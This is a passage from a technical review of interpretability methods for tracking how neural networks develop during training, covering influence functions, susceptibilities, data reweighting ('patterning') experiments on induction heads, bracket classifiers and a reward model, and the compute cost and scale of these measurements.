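Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured how the effect of one training example on another changes during training. Their measure, the Bayesian influence function, is the same kind of covariance as a susceptibility, but the observable is the loss on a single example:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ).

Here ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on examples i and j, and the covariance is over the localised posterior. A negative value means giving example i more weight would lower the loss on example j. All the network's weights move during sampling, so one set of samples at a checkpoint gives the influence between every pair of examples.

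Lee and colleagues predicted that influence can peak or change sign at a transition. Suppose the posterior is split between two regions of weights, with probability π in one and 1 − π in the other. The covariance is then the average covariance within the regions plus

π(1 − π) ΔᵢΔⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the difference between the regions in the average loss on example i. If the covariance within each region is −0.1, with Δᵢ = 2 and Δⱼ = 1, the influence is 0.1 when all the probability is in one region and −0.4 when the split is even. It changes sign as the transition begins and changes back as it ends. The extra term is largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so a peak can also help to identify what is changing.

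This argument does not apply directly to the measurements, because the sampler starts at one checkpoint and the pull towards that checkpoint usually keeps it from visiting both regions. A peak in the measured influence is therefore more likely to come from changes within one region.

Lee and colleagues first tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example helps the network learn about the sparrow while the network is separating animals from plants, but interferes once the network starts to separate mammals from birds. The harmful influence between two items peaks at about the time the network begins to distinguish them.

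Retraining without the dog example produced similar curves, but this agreement is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues displayed the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results. They also ran a more demanding test in which they removed the dog example for only 100 passes through the data. Removing it helped the network learn about the cat most around pass 6,000 and hurt most around pass 3,000, which are also when the influence reaches its highest and lowest values.

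They then applied the method to the 14-million-weight Pythia model and averaged the influence between tokens of different kinds. Opening and closing brackets help each other very early in training and interfere with each other later. The influence among induction patterns starts to strengthen at about step 128, peaks near step 30,000 and then weakens. Such an early increase could have a simpler cause than induction, because tokens that repeat in ordinary text share other properties, such as often being content words.

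A second experiment removed this ambiguity by using sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through, with no tokens shared between sequences. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart, so Lee and colleagues trained a new copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and levelled off, while influence involving the unrepeated halves stayed low. The induction heads' attention to earlier matches began to rise just before the influence did, so measuring influence detected the change, but no earlier than measuring attention did.

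Lee and colleagues also tested whether influence shows when extra data would be useful. In a 3-million-weight model, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point in each run. The earliest interventions delayed the induction heads or stopped stable ones from forming. Interventions starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form earlier, some by step 5,000 instead of about 7,000. By then, the influence among induction tokens had generally become more negative, as predicted. But any other quantity that changed steadily over the first 6,000 steps would have ranked the interventions in the same order, so the experiment is better evidence that timing matters than that influence identifies the best time.

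### Networks learning from physical data

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also follows susceptibilities across checkpoints, but the data shift is a change in a physical quantity. One of its networks predicts the motion of 64 particles in a box. The shift gives more weight to states with large collision forces:

qₕ(x) ∝ q(x) exp(hψ(x)),

where ψ(x) is the total collision force in state x. The observable is the training loss when only the weights of the attention heads move. Attention is the only route by which information about one particle reaches another in this network, so the heads are essential for predicting collisions between particles.

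The susceptibility of the heads is positive early in training, then drops quickly below zero while the loss on colliding particles falls rapidly. After the drop, variations in the heads that increase the overall loss do so most in states with strong collisions, as one would expect once the heads are handling collisions. The susceptibility of the whole model stays flat throughout training.

This change of sign is the clearest candidate for a stage boundary in any of these studies. However, the researchers had to choose collision force as the probe, and the loss on colliding particles shows the same event directly. Several physical quantities can share one set of samples, as probe datasets can.

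A second network, with 15 million weights, fills in a 16-by-16 grid one site at a time. Every training grid contains a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. Before grids without a path are discarded, each site is occupied with probability h, which varies between 0.35 and 0.6. The susceptibility to h is negative when h is below about 0.475 and positive when it is above, and it moves towards zero during training. The researchers interpret this as the network adjusting to the range of h, which is not specific to paths.

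The researchers got a different result when they counted only the loss at critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to remain possible. This susceptibility, which the average over all sites had hidden, was positive throughout and largest for small values of h. They concluded that grids with a small h would make it easier to learn about paths. When they retrained the network with more of these grids, it learned to generate tall connected clusters sooner.

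### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

Baker and colleagues define the local susceptibility at a minimum of the loss, so checkpoints in the middle of training raise the same problem as they do for the LLC. A simple slope shows how this can affect the result. Suppose that the training loss near a checkpoint is gw and that the data shift changes the loss by dw. The pull towards the checkpoint gives the posterior a variance of 1/γ, and the susceptibility of the training loss is

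χ = −gd/γ.

This value depends on how steep the two slopes are and whether they have the same sign, but not on curvature. The gradient g is zero at a minimum, so the term disappears there. A curve can therefore change during training because the gradient is shrinking, even if the head's role stays the same.

Even a shallow slope can produce this effect. With Baker and colleagues' sampler settings, the susceptibility in the earlier quadratic example is about −0.000009 at the minimum. Adding slopes of 0.06 for both g and d would double it. The early parts of the curves, such as the fall in the spacing average from step 1,000, are probably affected most.

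Repeating the measurement with a stronger pull could separate the contributions of slope and curvature. When the pull dominates, doubling γ halves the slope's contribution and cuts the curvature's to a quarter.

Influence is less affected by this problem. The loss on a single example usually has a slope even where the average loss is at a minimum, so influence includes a comparison of gradients both during and after training. Lee and colleagues are right that the covariance is well defined at any checkpoint, and its meaning is also fairly stable. But if the gradient comparison dominates, researchers could compute it without a sampler. The physical-data study included a related comparison on the grid network, which ranked the values of h consistently, as the susceptibility at critical sites did, but changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths.

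The sampler's movement can also distort the estimate. For the grid network, the researchers discarded the first 9,728 of 10,240 sampling steps. They also looked for one set of sampler settings that kept the loss stable at every checkpoint they tested, but they did not systematically test how the susceptibilities depend on those settings. Lee and colleagues discarded no steps for Pythia, so their samples include the sampler's initial movement away from the checkpoint. If the loss slopes at the checkpoint, this movement can change the losses on many tokens together, and the covariance then includes the drift as if it were a shared response.

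## Testing susceptibilities by changing the training data

A susceptibility should predict how a model would respond to different data, so a direct test is to change the data and train again. A curve that moves during a known stage is weaker evidence, because many other quantities move then too. For example, Olsson and colleagues noticed in 2022 that models get much better at using their context just as induction heads form, and they suggested that the heads drive a wide range of in-context abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-weight model without any loss on tokens that an induction circuit could predict. The model copied far less well and never showed the usual sudden improvement. But on 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for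 an ordinary model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. This suggests that the ability to produce new answers can develop largely without strong copying, although the two appear together in ordinary training.

### Inverting the response matrix

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet use the response matrix in reverse. They choose a change they want in the model's structure and solve for the reweighting of the data that should produce it. Let χ have one row per component and one column per token in context. If dh lists small changes in the tokens' weights, the components' posterior averages change by

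dμ = χ dh,

leaving out a factor of nβ. For a wanted change dμ*, the reweighting is

dh = χ† dμ*,

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. There are far more tokens than components, so many reweightings would give the same change, and the pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose one component responds to two tokens with strengths 3 and 4, and the aim is to raise its average by 1. The pseudo-inverse gives weight changes of 0.12 and 0.16, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Using only the more responsive token would take a change of 0.25, which has a larger square than the other two squares combined.

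The singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into modes:

χ = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Each mode pairs a pattern of tokens vₖ with a pattern of components uₖ. Shifting the data along vₖ moves the components along uₖ with strength σₖ, so the inverse has to divide by σₖ:

dh = Σ (uₖ · dμ*) vₖ / σₖ.

In the 3-million-weight language model, the leading component accounts for 95.75% of the variance and the second for 2.24%. Variance is proportional to the square of σ, so moving the model a given distance along the second component requires a reweighting about 6.5 times as large as the one needed along the first.

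Dividing by σ also magnifies errors in weak directions. If the true σ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4, the reweighting is 25% too large, while the same error on a σ of 10 changes it by only 1%. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small positive number. This damps the weak directions but introduces some bias.

### Making the induction circuit form earlier, or not at all

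The language-model experiment targets one direction, the second principal component, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads. For that target the formula reduces to following v₂, so reweighting tokens according to their PC scores was enough.

The researchers measured the scores in the finished model, on enough text for about 4,000 training steps. They then trained new models on this text for about 20,000 steps, going through it several times. Tokens with a score below −2, which are mostly strong induction patterns, got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, depending on the setting. Tokens with a score above 0 kept a weight of 1, and between −2 and 0 the weight varied linearly with the score. Each setting had four models. The models with a weight of 1 on every token are the control, because they saw the same repeated text.

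| Weight on strong induction tokens | Induction heads | Variance share of second component, one model each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than at weight 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger still, often three | 2.16% |

The researchers judged the heads by how much attention they gave to the token after an earlier match. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. At weight 0, the susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of their normal size, and the susceptibilities to word endings and numbers also changed somewhat. On the original data, the control model had the lowest loss and the weight-0 model the highest. The variance share in the last column can show that the circuit is missing, but it doesn't rise with the circuit's strength.

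The ordered response to four weights is good causal evidence that these tokens drive the circuit. The experiment lacks a control that takes the same amount of weight away from other tokens, but Şahin and colleagues ran one for their own mask, which removes any token that completes a pair seen earlier in the context (31.7% of the training data). After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time. The rate was 93.5% with the same number of tokens masked at random, and 13.3% with the induction tokens masked.

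That comparison also limits how much credit susceptibilities deserve. A rule that matches repeated pairs suppressed the circuit without any sampling, so the patterning result mainly confirms that the second component was interpreted correctly. It would be more impressive to find a training pattern that nobody suspected, reweight it, and see the predicted structure change.

The experiment also does not test the equation's quantitative predictions. The direction v₂ contrasts induction patterns with word endings, so following it exactly would have meant lowering the weight of word endings whenever induction patterns gained weight. The researchers changed the weight of only one of the two. They measured success by attention, susceptibilities and loss, and did not compare the predicted change in the heads' posterior averages with the actual change.

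### Choosing between two rules for brackets

Another experiment in *Patterning* concerns which of two rules a network learns. Small transformers classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set leaves out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets of each type. Its accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if it checks the nesting and near 0 if it counts.

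The researchers tried to change the LLC of each solution. When the losses are equal, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower LLC by odds of about n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference in LLC. They measured whole-model susceptibilities on 1,024 strings in 30 existing networks, then compared three networks that had learned nesting with three that had learned counting. The strings that should most raise the LLC of nesting were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. From the strings that should most raise the LLC of counting, the researchers chose those whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two. They generated thousands of new strings of each kind, put several copies of each string into the training set in place of other incorrect strings, and trained 100 networks on each version of the training set.

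| Training data | Intended effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The almost-equal strings shifted the results the other way, though less strongly. The researchers think the effect was weaker because these strings were already more common. About 3,700 in 100,000 random strings were almost-equal, compared with about 500 that were almost-nested. The experiment had no control with arbitrary replacement strings, but a general effect of disturbing the data would not shift the results in opposite directions.

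The failed LLC prediction matters despite the successful outcome, because the explanation that led to the choice of strings was wrong. The almost-equal strings should have made counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. Either effect favors nesting. The researchers suggest that the change to the training data was too large for a first-order estimate. They had also simplified the answer by hand, leaving out equally extreme correct strings because they could not interpret them.

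The Bayesian odds are a poor guide to ordinary training here as well. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC would give odds of 200,000 to 1, but some networks trained on the original data reached one solution and some reached the other. Unless the two LLCs are almost equal, the random start and the order of the data must have affected which solution a network reached, in ways not captured by the posterior.

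### Stunting one fin and growing another

In its appendix, *Patterning* tests a simpler question, whether the arrangement of tokens in susceptibility space changes with the training data. The researchers chose edits to the training data by looking at the UMAP plots, without inverting anything. To stunt the spacing fin, they replaced each run of spaces with a single space. After retraining, the fin's tokens spread out towards one end of the body. The retrained model's loss was slightly higher than the original model's on the original text, but almost the same on text without long runs of spaces, so the damage seems to have been mostly limited to those runs.

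To produce a similar structure for brackets, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets, which made them about 13 times as common. A new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters, and the loss on ordinary text hardly changed.

The stunted fin is the better evidence, because both models received the original text and differed only in their training. For the new fin, the researchers plotted the retrained model on text with the added brackets. Those long runs might have formed a similar pattern in the original model, and plotting it on the same text would show whether they did. In both cases, susceptibilities to numbers also shifted a little, although neither edit involved numbers.

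### Removing style bias from reward models

In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied the method to a much larger model, a reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to get high scores. Reward models learn from pairs of answers labelled with the preferred one, and they tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers whatever the content. The researchers trained theirs on 74,508 pairs.

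They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts with right and wrong answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. On its Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and on the Hard ones the wrong answer does. On the Normal ones the styles match. The observables were the model's losses on these three splits, so this experiment says nothing about attention heads. The target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, in the proportions (2, −1, −2). Each training pair j then got the weight

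ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ† dμ*)ⱼ,

with α = 250. For 5.3% of the pairs the weight was negative, and the researchers handled these by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They also tried a finer target, with separate losses for five kinds of prompt.

| Accuracy, mean of five seeds | Ordinary training | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
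| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-loss target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. This is roughly what removing a bias should do, because the bias had been helping on Easy. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose by 36 points and reached the same level as Easy, while on code it barely changed.

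The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the right answer is to help. Easy accuracy on these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on Hard. The fifteen-loss target nearly avoided the problem but lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

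A baseline reweighted pairs by length alone, at the same overall strength as patterning. In a single run, it raised Hard to 72.0% but lowered Easy to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 by 9.4 points. The baseline was not tuned, and it overshot so badly that a gentler version might have been competitive with patterning. A control that shuffled patterning's own weights among the pairs would also help. The closest published method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a trained model without retraining. Its best gain on Hard was 13.2 points, on a different reward model.

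The researchers used RM-Bench for both the target and the main result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is a held-out test. The transfer results are reassuring, since the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

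### Perturbing the optimiser instead

A susceptibility is estimated from samples around one checkpoint. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) instead measured a response by continuing the training of one-layer transformers that were learning to add numbers modulo 97. From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong trained two copies of the network on the same batches. In one copy, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it. Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The response is the difference between the two copies in the logarithm of the test loss after 500 steps.

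Repeating this three times per checkpoint, with new batches each time, separates real differences between checkpoints from chance. The measure is

ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats).

At 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 0.1334/(0.1334 + 0.0094), or about 0.93, of the variation in the response, so the response was highly reproducible for a given checkpoint. This share fell to 0.59 by 1,000 steps and 0.53 by 2,000. The checkpoints still differed, but the variation from randomness in continued training had grown faster than the differences between them.

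Truong then tried to recognise the training state without any intervention, using fifteen measurements of the weights, internal activity and gradients. Within a run, these helped to predict the response better than the loss and the size of the weights alone. It was harder to match each checkpoint with one from a separately trained network that would respond similarly. Adding the measurements improved the matches by 16.1%, but a placebo, in which Truong shuffled the measurements' extra information between runs, also improved them and did at least as well as the real measurements in 30% of trials.

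This failure doesn't count directly against susceptibilities, because none of the fifteen measurements is one. Susceptibilities measure the response to a change in the data, and can do so for a single head, whereas the experiment changed the optimiser and tracked the loss of the whole network. The matching test could also easily have missed a weak signal, since it became reliable only for a signal 7.7 times as large as the one the measurements carried. Truong's argument that the test was sensitive enough therefore seems too strong.

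The result is still a reason for caution when using susceptibilities to compare runs, because a quantity can track progress within one run without showing that two networks are at the same stage. If two seeds had similar response matrices, we would still need to test whether the networks react alike when training changes. The reproducibility measurement could be easily adapted by branching from a checkpoint, giving some tokens slightly more weight for a few hundred steps, and comparing the average change over repeats with the covariance. Lee and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they removed one example from a toy network's training for 100 passes.

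### How far one checkpoint can predict a run

The size of the predicted change is the least reliable part. In the reward-model experiment, α times β was about 1, so the first-order formula predicted that the Hard loss would fall by about 2. Loss cannot fall below zero, so this was impossible unless the Hard loss started above 2, and a model that gives both answers even odds has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that they were far outside the range where the formula holds, and they use it only for direction. Elliott and Murfet likewise describe the strength of the intervention as a separate choice.

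The predicted direction has held up better, but under favourable conditions. In every reweighting that used susceptibilities, the researchers measured them on finished models that already contained the structure or bias in question, then applied that knowledge from the start of a new run. This is closer to using knowledge of the outcome than to forecasting it. The reward-model run was also short, at about 1,160 steps, and started from a pretrained language model.

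Over a longer run, an example's effect can change sign. In the toy network that learned about animals and plants, the dog example first helped with the sparrow and later interfered. If extra weight on an example helps for 2,000 steps and then hurts by the same amount per step for the next 6,000, an estimate at step 1,000 has the wrong sign for the total effect, even if it is exact at that step. Induction patterns may be an easier case, if extra weight on them helps the circuit throughout training.

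When the structure already exists and the same data support it throughout, a one-checkpoint estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to which data to change. It predicts poorly how much will change, and nobody has shown that it can forecast a structure that has not yet formed. *Patterning* describes a plan to adjust the data repeatedly during training, so each estimate would only need to hold until the next one. A fair test would start from a checkpoint before the induction heads form, choose the tokens from susceptibilities measured there, and compare the result with both a random mask and the simple rule for repeated pairs.

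## Cost and resolution of the four measurements

Loss curves and trajectory PCA need little enough compute to run on every saved checkpoint. The LLC and susceptibilities both need samples from the localised posterior, so researchers have to choose which checkpoints to use them on. With the settings Carroll and colleagues used for their regression transformers, one LLC estimate takes about as much compute as recording the model's outputs at 192,000 checkpoints.

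| | Loss curve | LLC curve | Trajectory PCA | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | Checkpoints and test examples | Checkpoints, training data, a sampler | All checkpoints' outputs on the same examples | As for the LLC, plus chosen components and probe data |
| Passes per checkpoint | Forward only, hundreds of sequences | Forward and backward, 0.4 to 33 million sequences | Forward only, 16 to 10,000 sequences | Forward and backward for each component, then forward for each probe |
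| Tuning | Almost none | Step size, nβ, γ, chain length | Choice of inputs, smoothing | As for the LLC |
| Storage | One number per checkpoint | Full weights of each checkpoint | One row of outputs per checkpoint | Full weights, plus a response matrix |
| Resolution in time | Every step for training loss | Checkpoint spacing and sampler noise | Checkpoint spacing and smoothing | Usually coarsest, because of cost |
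| Resolution by component | None | Only with a weight-refined LLC | None | One value per component |
| Resolution by data | Any split of the examples | Only with a data-refined LLC | Individual inputs, through the loadings | A dataset, or one token in context |
| Typical false alarm | A change in the learning rate | A shrinking gradient | A turn that a random walk also makes | A shrinking gradient, or one curve in hundreds turning by chance |
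| Typical miss | A skill that affects few tokens | Two changes that offset each other | A change in the weights that leaves the outputs alone | A component or probe that nobody chose |

### The cost of one training run's measurements

A forward pass runs the network on an input to get its output. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which works back through the layers, and the two together take roughly as much compute as three forward passes. Carroll and colleagues report their compute use in hours. We calculated the totals below by multiplying the settings in their appendix.

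| Task | Calculation | Sequences | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 150,000 × 1,024 | 153.6 million gradients | 100% |
| Outputs at every checkpoint | 2,203 × 512 | 1.13 million forward passes | 0.24% |
| The same with 16 inputs | 2,203 × 16 | 35,248 forward passes | 0.008% |
| One LLC estimate | 8 × 4,000 × 1,024 | 32.8 million gradients | 21% |
| LLC at 20 checkpoints | 20 × the line above | 655 million gradients | 427% |

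The outputs used for trajectory PCA also give the loss on the same inputs, so a loss curve requires no extra forward passes. The PCA itself adds little computation, because the matrix for one run has only 2,203 rows and 8,192 columns.

Carroll and colleagues report that each training run took 3 to 4 hours on a TPU and that LLC estimation took about one TPU-hour per run. This agrees with the table if the hour covers a single checkpoint, since 21% of 3 to 4 hours is 0.6 to 0.9 hours. An hour is too short for a whole LLC curve at these settings, because a TPU running at the speed of training would finish only one or two estimates.

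Carroll and colleagues discarded the first 2,500 of each chain's 4,000 steps to let the chain settle. They averaged losses that the sampler had already computed, so the averaging took no further passes. For the 3-million-weight language model, Hoogland and colleagues used 20 × 200 × 100, or 400,000, sequence gradients per checkpoint. This is about 80 times fewer than Carroll and colleagues used, though each sequence was much longer. The compute needed for an LLC curve therefore depends as much on chain length and batch size as on the number of checkpoints.

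Tuning can take more compute than the estimates themselves. Carroll and colleagues chose the step size and nβ by trying a grid of values on several runs and checkpoints, with chains of 1,500 steps. If each trial used eight chains and the full batch size, it took 8% of the compute of a training run. A grid of 30 combinations at one checkpoint would then take as much compute as 2.4 training runs.

Even after this tuning, most of the chains were far from convergence by one standard diagnostic. Carroll and colleagues discounted this result because the remaining drift was below 1% at most of the checkpoints they examined. That is reasonable for the large differences they were studying, but a drift of 1 or 2% could matter for a small stage. In the language model, the LLC rises by about 49 before LM3 and then falls by 1.57. A 2% error on that rise would be nearly two thirds the size of the fall,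 and could distort the measured fall unless the error was the same at neighbouring checkpoints.

Trajectory PCA also needs less storage. At four bytes per weight, one of the 2.65-million-weight transformers takes 10.6 megabytes, so 2,203 checkpoints take about 23 gigabytes, while the outputs for the whole run take 72 megabytes. A team that recorded outputs during training could delete most of the weights, but it could then no longer estimate an LLC or switch off a head at the steps it had deleted. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's running averages, which triple the checkpoint's size with Adam, the optimiser used here.

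### What susceptibilities add

For one checkpoint, Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of susceptibilities as

mC(T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C the number of samples, T the cost of a training step, F the cost of a forward pass on a batch, and k the number of probe datasets. Their sampler settings turn this into numbers, if each draw is one sampler step. Four chains of 200 draws with batches of 64 make 51,200 sequence gradients. The language model has 16 heads, and the estimator also needs samples in which all the weights move, so there are 17 sets of samples and about 870,000 gradients.

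At every draw, the researchers also compute the loss on a batch from each probe dataset. For 13 datasets, this takes 11.3 million forward passes per checkpoint, or about 81% of the total compute. Drawing the sampled models takes the other 19%.

The balance shifts further for per-token susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues halved the number of draws, cut the batch size to 16, and ran 160 sequences from each dataset through every sampled model. The next table compares these settings with those Wang and colleagues used for their 9-billion-weight reward model in *Patterning in Practice*. The A100 and B200 are Nvidia processors, and the B200 is much faster.

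| Measurement at one checkpoint | Sets of samples | Gradients for sampling | Forward passes for evaluation | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads, 13 datasets | 17 | 870,000 | 11.3 million | 7 A100-hours |
| 16 heads, 2.1 million tokens | 17 | 109,000 | 14.1 million | 200 A100-hours |
| Reward model, 74,508 training pairs | 1 | 192,000 pairs | 31.4 million pairs | 2,000 B200-hours |

The 7 hours are an average per checkpoint, based on ten processors that each worked for about 20 hours to cover 29 checkpoints. The 200 hours are one model's share of a job that covered four seeds. The first two measurements should take about the same time, judging by their number of passes, yet the second took 29 times as long. Handling millions of separate token losses may explain part of the gap, but Baker and colleagues do not break down the time. Counts of passes are more reliable for comparing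 how computing time grows than for predicting the total.

The costs grow in different ways:

- Each extra component needs its own samples and its own evaluations on every probe, so doubling the number of heads nearly doubles the whole cost.
- Extra probe data needs only forward passes. One sequence gives the losses on 1,023 tokens, so the cost depends on the number of sequences. Taking one token from each sequence would give more varied data at about a thousand times the price per token.
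- All the heads share the samples in which every weight moves. Those samples also give a whole-model LLC, and the head-only samples give each head's weight-refined LLC, with no further sampling.

Researchers can test new probes on old samples if they have saved the sampled weights. For the small language model, 800 full copies of the weights take about 10 gigabytes. For the reward model, 400 copies would take about 7 terabytes at two bytes per weight. But sampling used only about 2% of the compute for the reward model, so running the sampler again would add little compute.

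Evaluating the reward model's samples took a lot of compute because the researchers wanted a value for every training pair. Training the reward model took one pass through those pairs. Measuring the susceptibilities took about as much compute as 140 such training runs, if each of the 400 sampled models went through the whole corpus. The resulting weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family, so Wang and colleagues did not have to repeat the measurement for each model.

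Baker and colleagues expect analysing a series of log-spaced checkpoints to take about as much compute as training. This estimate looks too low for the 3-million-weight model. Analysing its 29 checkpoints took the equivalent of about 400 million forward passes. Its 50,000 training steps would take that much compute only if each step used some 2,700 sequences. The estimate is more plausible for models trained on far more text.

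### When, in which component and on which data

The ordinary loss shows no step when the induction circuit forms in the small language model. Splitting the loss by token type helps, but only if someone thinks to do it. The LLC shows when the stage starts and ends but doesn't identify the heads or tokens involved.

Trajectory PCA shows when a change happens and which tokens it involves, without requiring the tokens to be sorted beforehand, but it cannot identify which heads are involved. A refined LLC can, and it gave separate times for the two induction heads. Susceptibilities link particular heads to particular tokens, but they have the lowest time resolution because Baker and colleagues could cover only 29 checkpoints.

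Separating susceptibilities by both component and data produces many curves, some of which may appear to turn by chance. If each of the small model's 208 susceptibility curves had a 5% chance of appearing to turn at a given step through noise alone, about ten would do so. The LLC gives one curve and trajectory PCA usually gives three, so a turn at a chosen step is less likely to be a chance result of checking many curves.

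None of these methods can locate a change more precisely than the interval between consecutive checkpoints. If the susceptibilities of two heads both change sign between steps 7,000 and 8,000, the checkpoints don't show which changed first. Only measurements recorded during training avoid this limit. The training loss is the usual example, but a training program could just as easily save the model's outputs on 16 fixed inputs every few steps.

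Smoothing coarsens the result again. Carroll and colleagues smoothed their curves with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 20, which probably means 20 checkpoints. Because they combined two kinds of checkpoint spacing, this width in training steps varies over the run. Around step 2,570, where the model trained on 16 tasks came closest to ridge, it is about 470 steps, or 18% of the training so far. Around step 145,000, it is about 1,900 steps, or 1.3% of the training so far. The late turning points are therefore better resolved relative to the training completed by then, even though the smoothing spans more steps.

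For the sampling methods, closely spaced checkpoints help only if the estimates are precise enough to tell neighbours apart. If the LLC rises by 1 over 1,000 steps and each estimate has an error of 0.5, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps gives more estimates to average, but the LLC changes by only 0.1 on average between neighbours, which is too little to distinguish them individually.

### The scale each method has reached

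Developers record the loss for models of any size. Researchers have also used trajectory PCA on large models, with up to 13 billion weights in Olsson and colleagues' study and 6.9 billion in Kishino and colleagues'.

Whole-model LLC estimates have also reached 6.9 billion weights, again in Pythia, according to Baker and colleagues. Measurements of single components have been made on smaller models. The same paper mentions refined LLC estimates in a 70-million-weight model and susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads of two larger ones. The susceptibilities cost about $2,000 per checkpoint at 410 million weights and $5,000 at 1.4 billion, so 20 checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $100,000. Baker and colleagues report preliminary signs that far fewer heads would be enough.

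The 9-billion-weight reward model is the largest network in the susceptibility studies, but that study used only one finished checkpoint and did not divide the network into components. Studies that follow susceptibilities through training have used much smaller networks. The grid network in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* has 15 million weights, about 1/600 as many as the reward model. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues called the use of susceptibilities on the largest current models an open question.

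*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a more basic problem than cost in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. With the usual pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected the pull and carried almost no information about the loss. An estimate from a model of this size may therefore describe networks that no longer behave like the checkpoint. The finding may not apply to the reward-model study, which used a much stronger pull and a sampler that rescales each weight's step. That study's reweighting also worked in practice.

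Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their samples inside a region where the predictions barely change. They also measured the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how fast the predictions change as the weights move in each direction. Its eigenvalues μᵢ are the curvatures along separate directions, and they give the quadratic part of the LLC estimate directly:

½ Σᵢ aμᵢ/(1 + aμᵢ), with a = nβ/γ.

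Suppose a component has curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01. With a = 1 the sum is 0.71, and with a = 100 it is 1.24, because the flattest direction now contributes. Once the eigenvalues are known, trying another temperature takes only arithmetic, whereas a sampler has to be rerun. This made it practical to cover 144 components at 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations. However, the formula treats a direction as unused if the loss rises as the fourth power along it, because such a direction has no curvature at the checkpoint.

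### Comparisons on the same checkpoints

Researchers have applied all four measurements to the 3-million-weight language model, but in separate studies that asked different questions. Neither Hoogland and colleagues nor Baker and colleagues tested all four against an independent list of events, with the same checkpoints and the same amount of computing. Without such a test, no one can measure how often each method gives a false alarm or misses a change.

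Carroll and colleagues come closer to comparing three of the methods. The second PC score and the loss on new tasks both show the turns away from ridge. The LLC curves, which take more compute, show them clearly only for some of the smaller task sets.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the LLC, though. The loss on new tasks and the PC scores both come from the model's outputs, and the researchers knew to look at new tasks. The LLC's general fall late in training may have hidden some of the turns, but that fall is itself a change that the other two curves hardly show.

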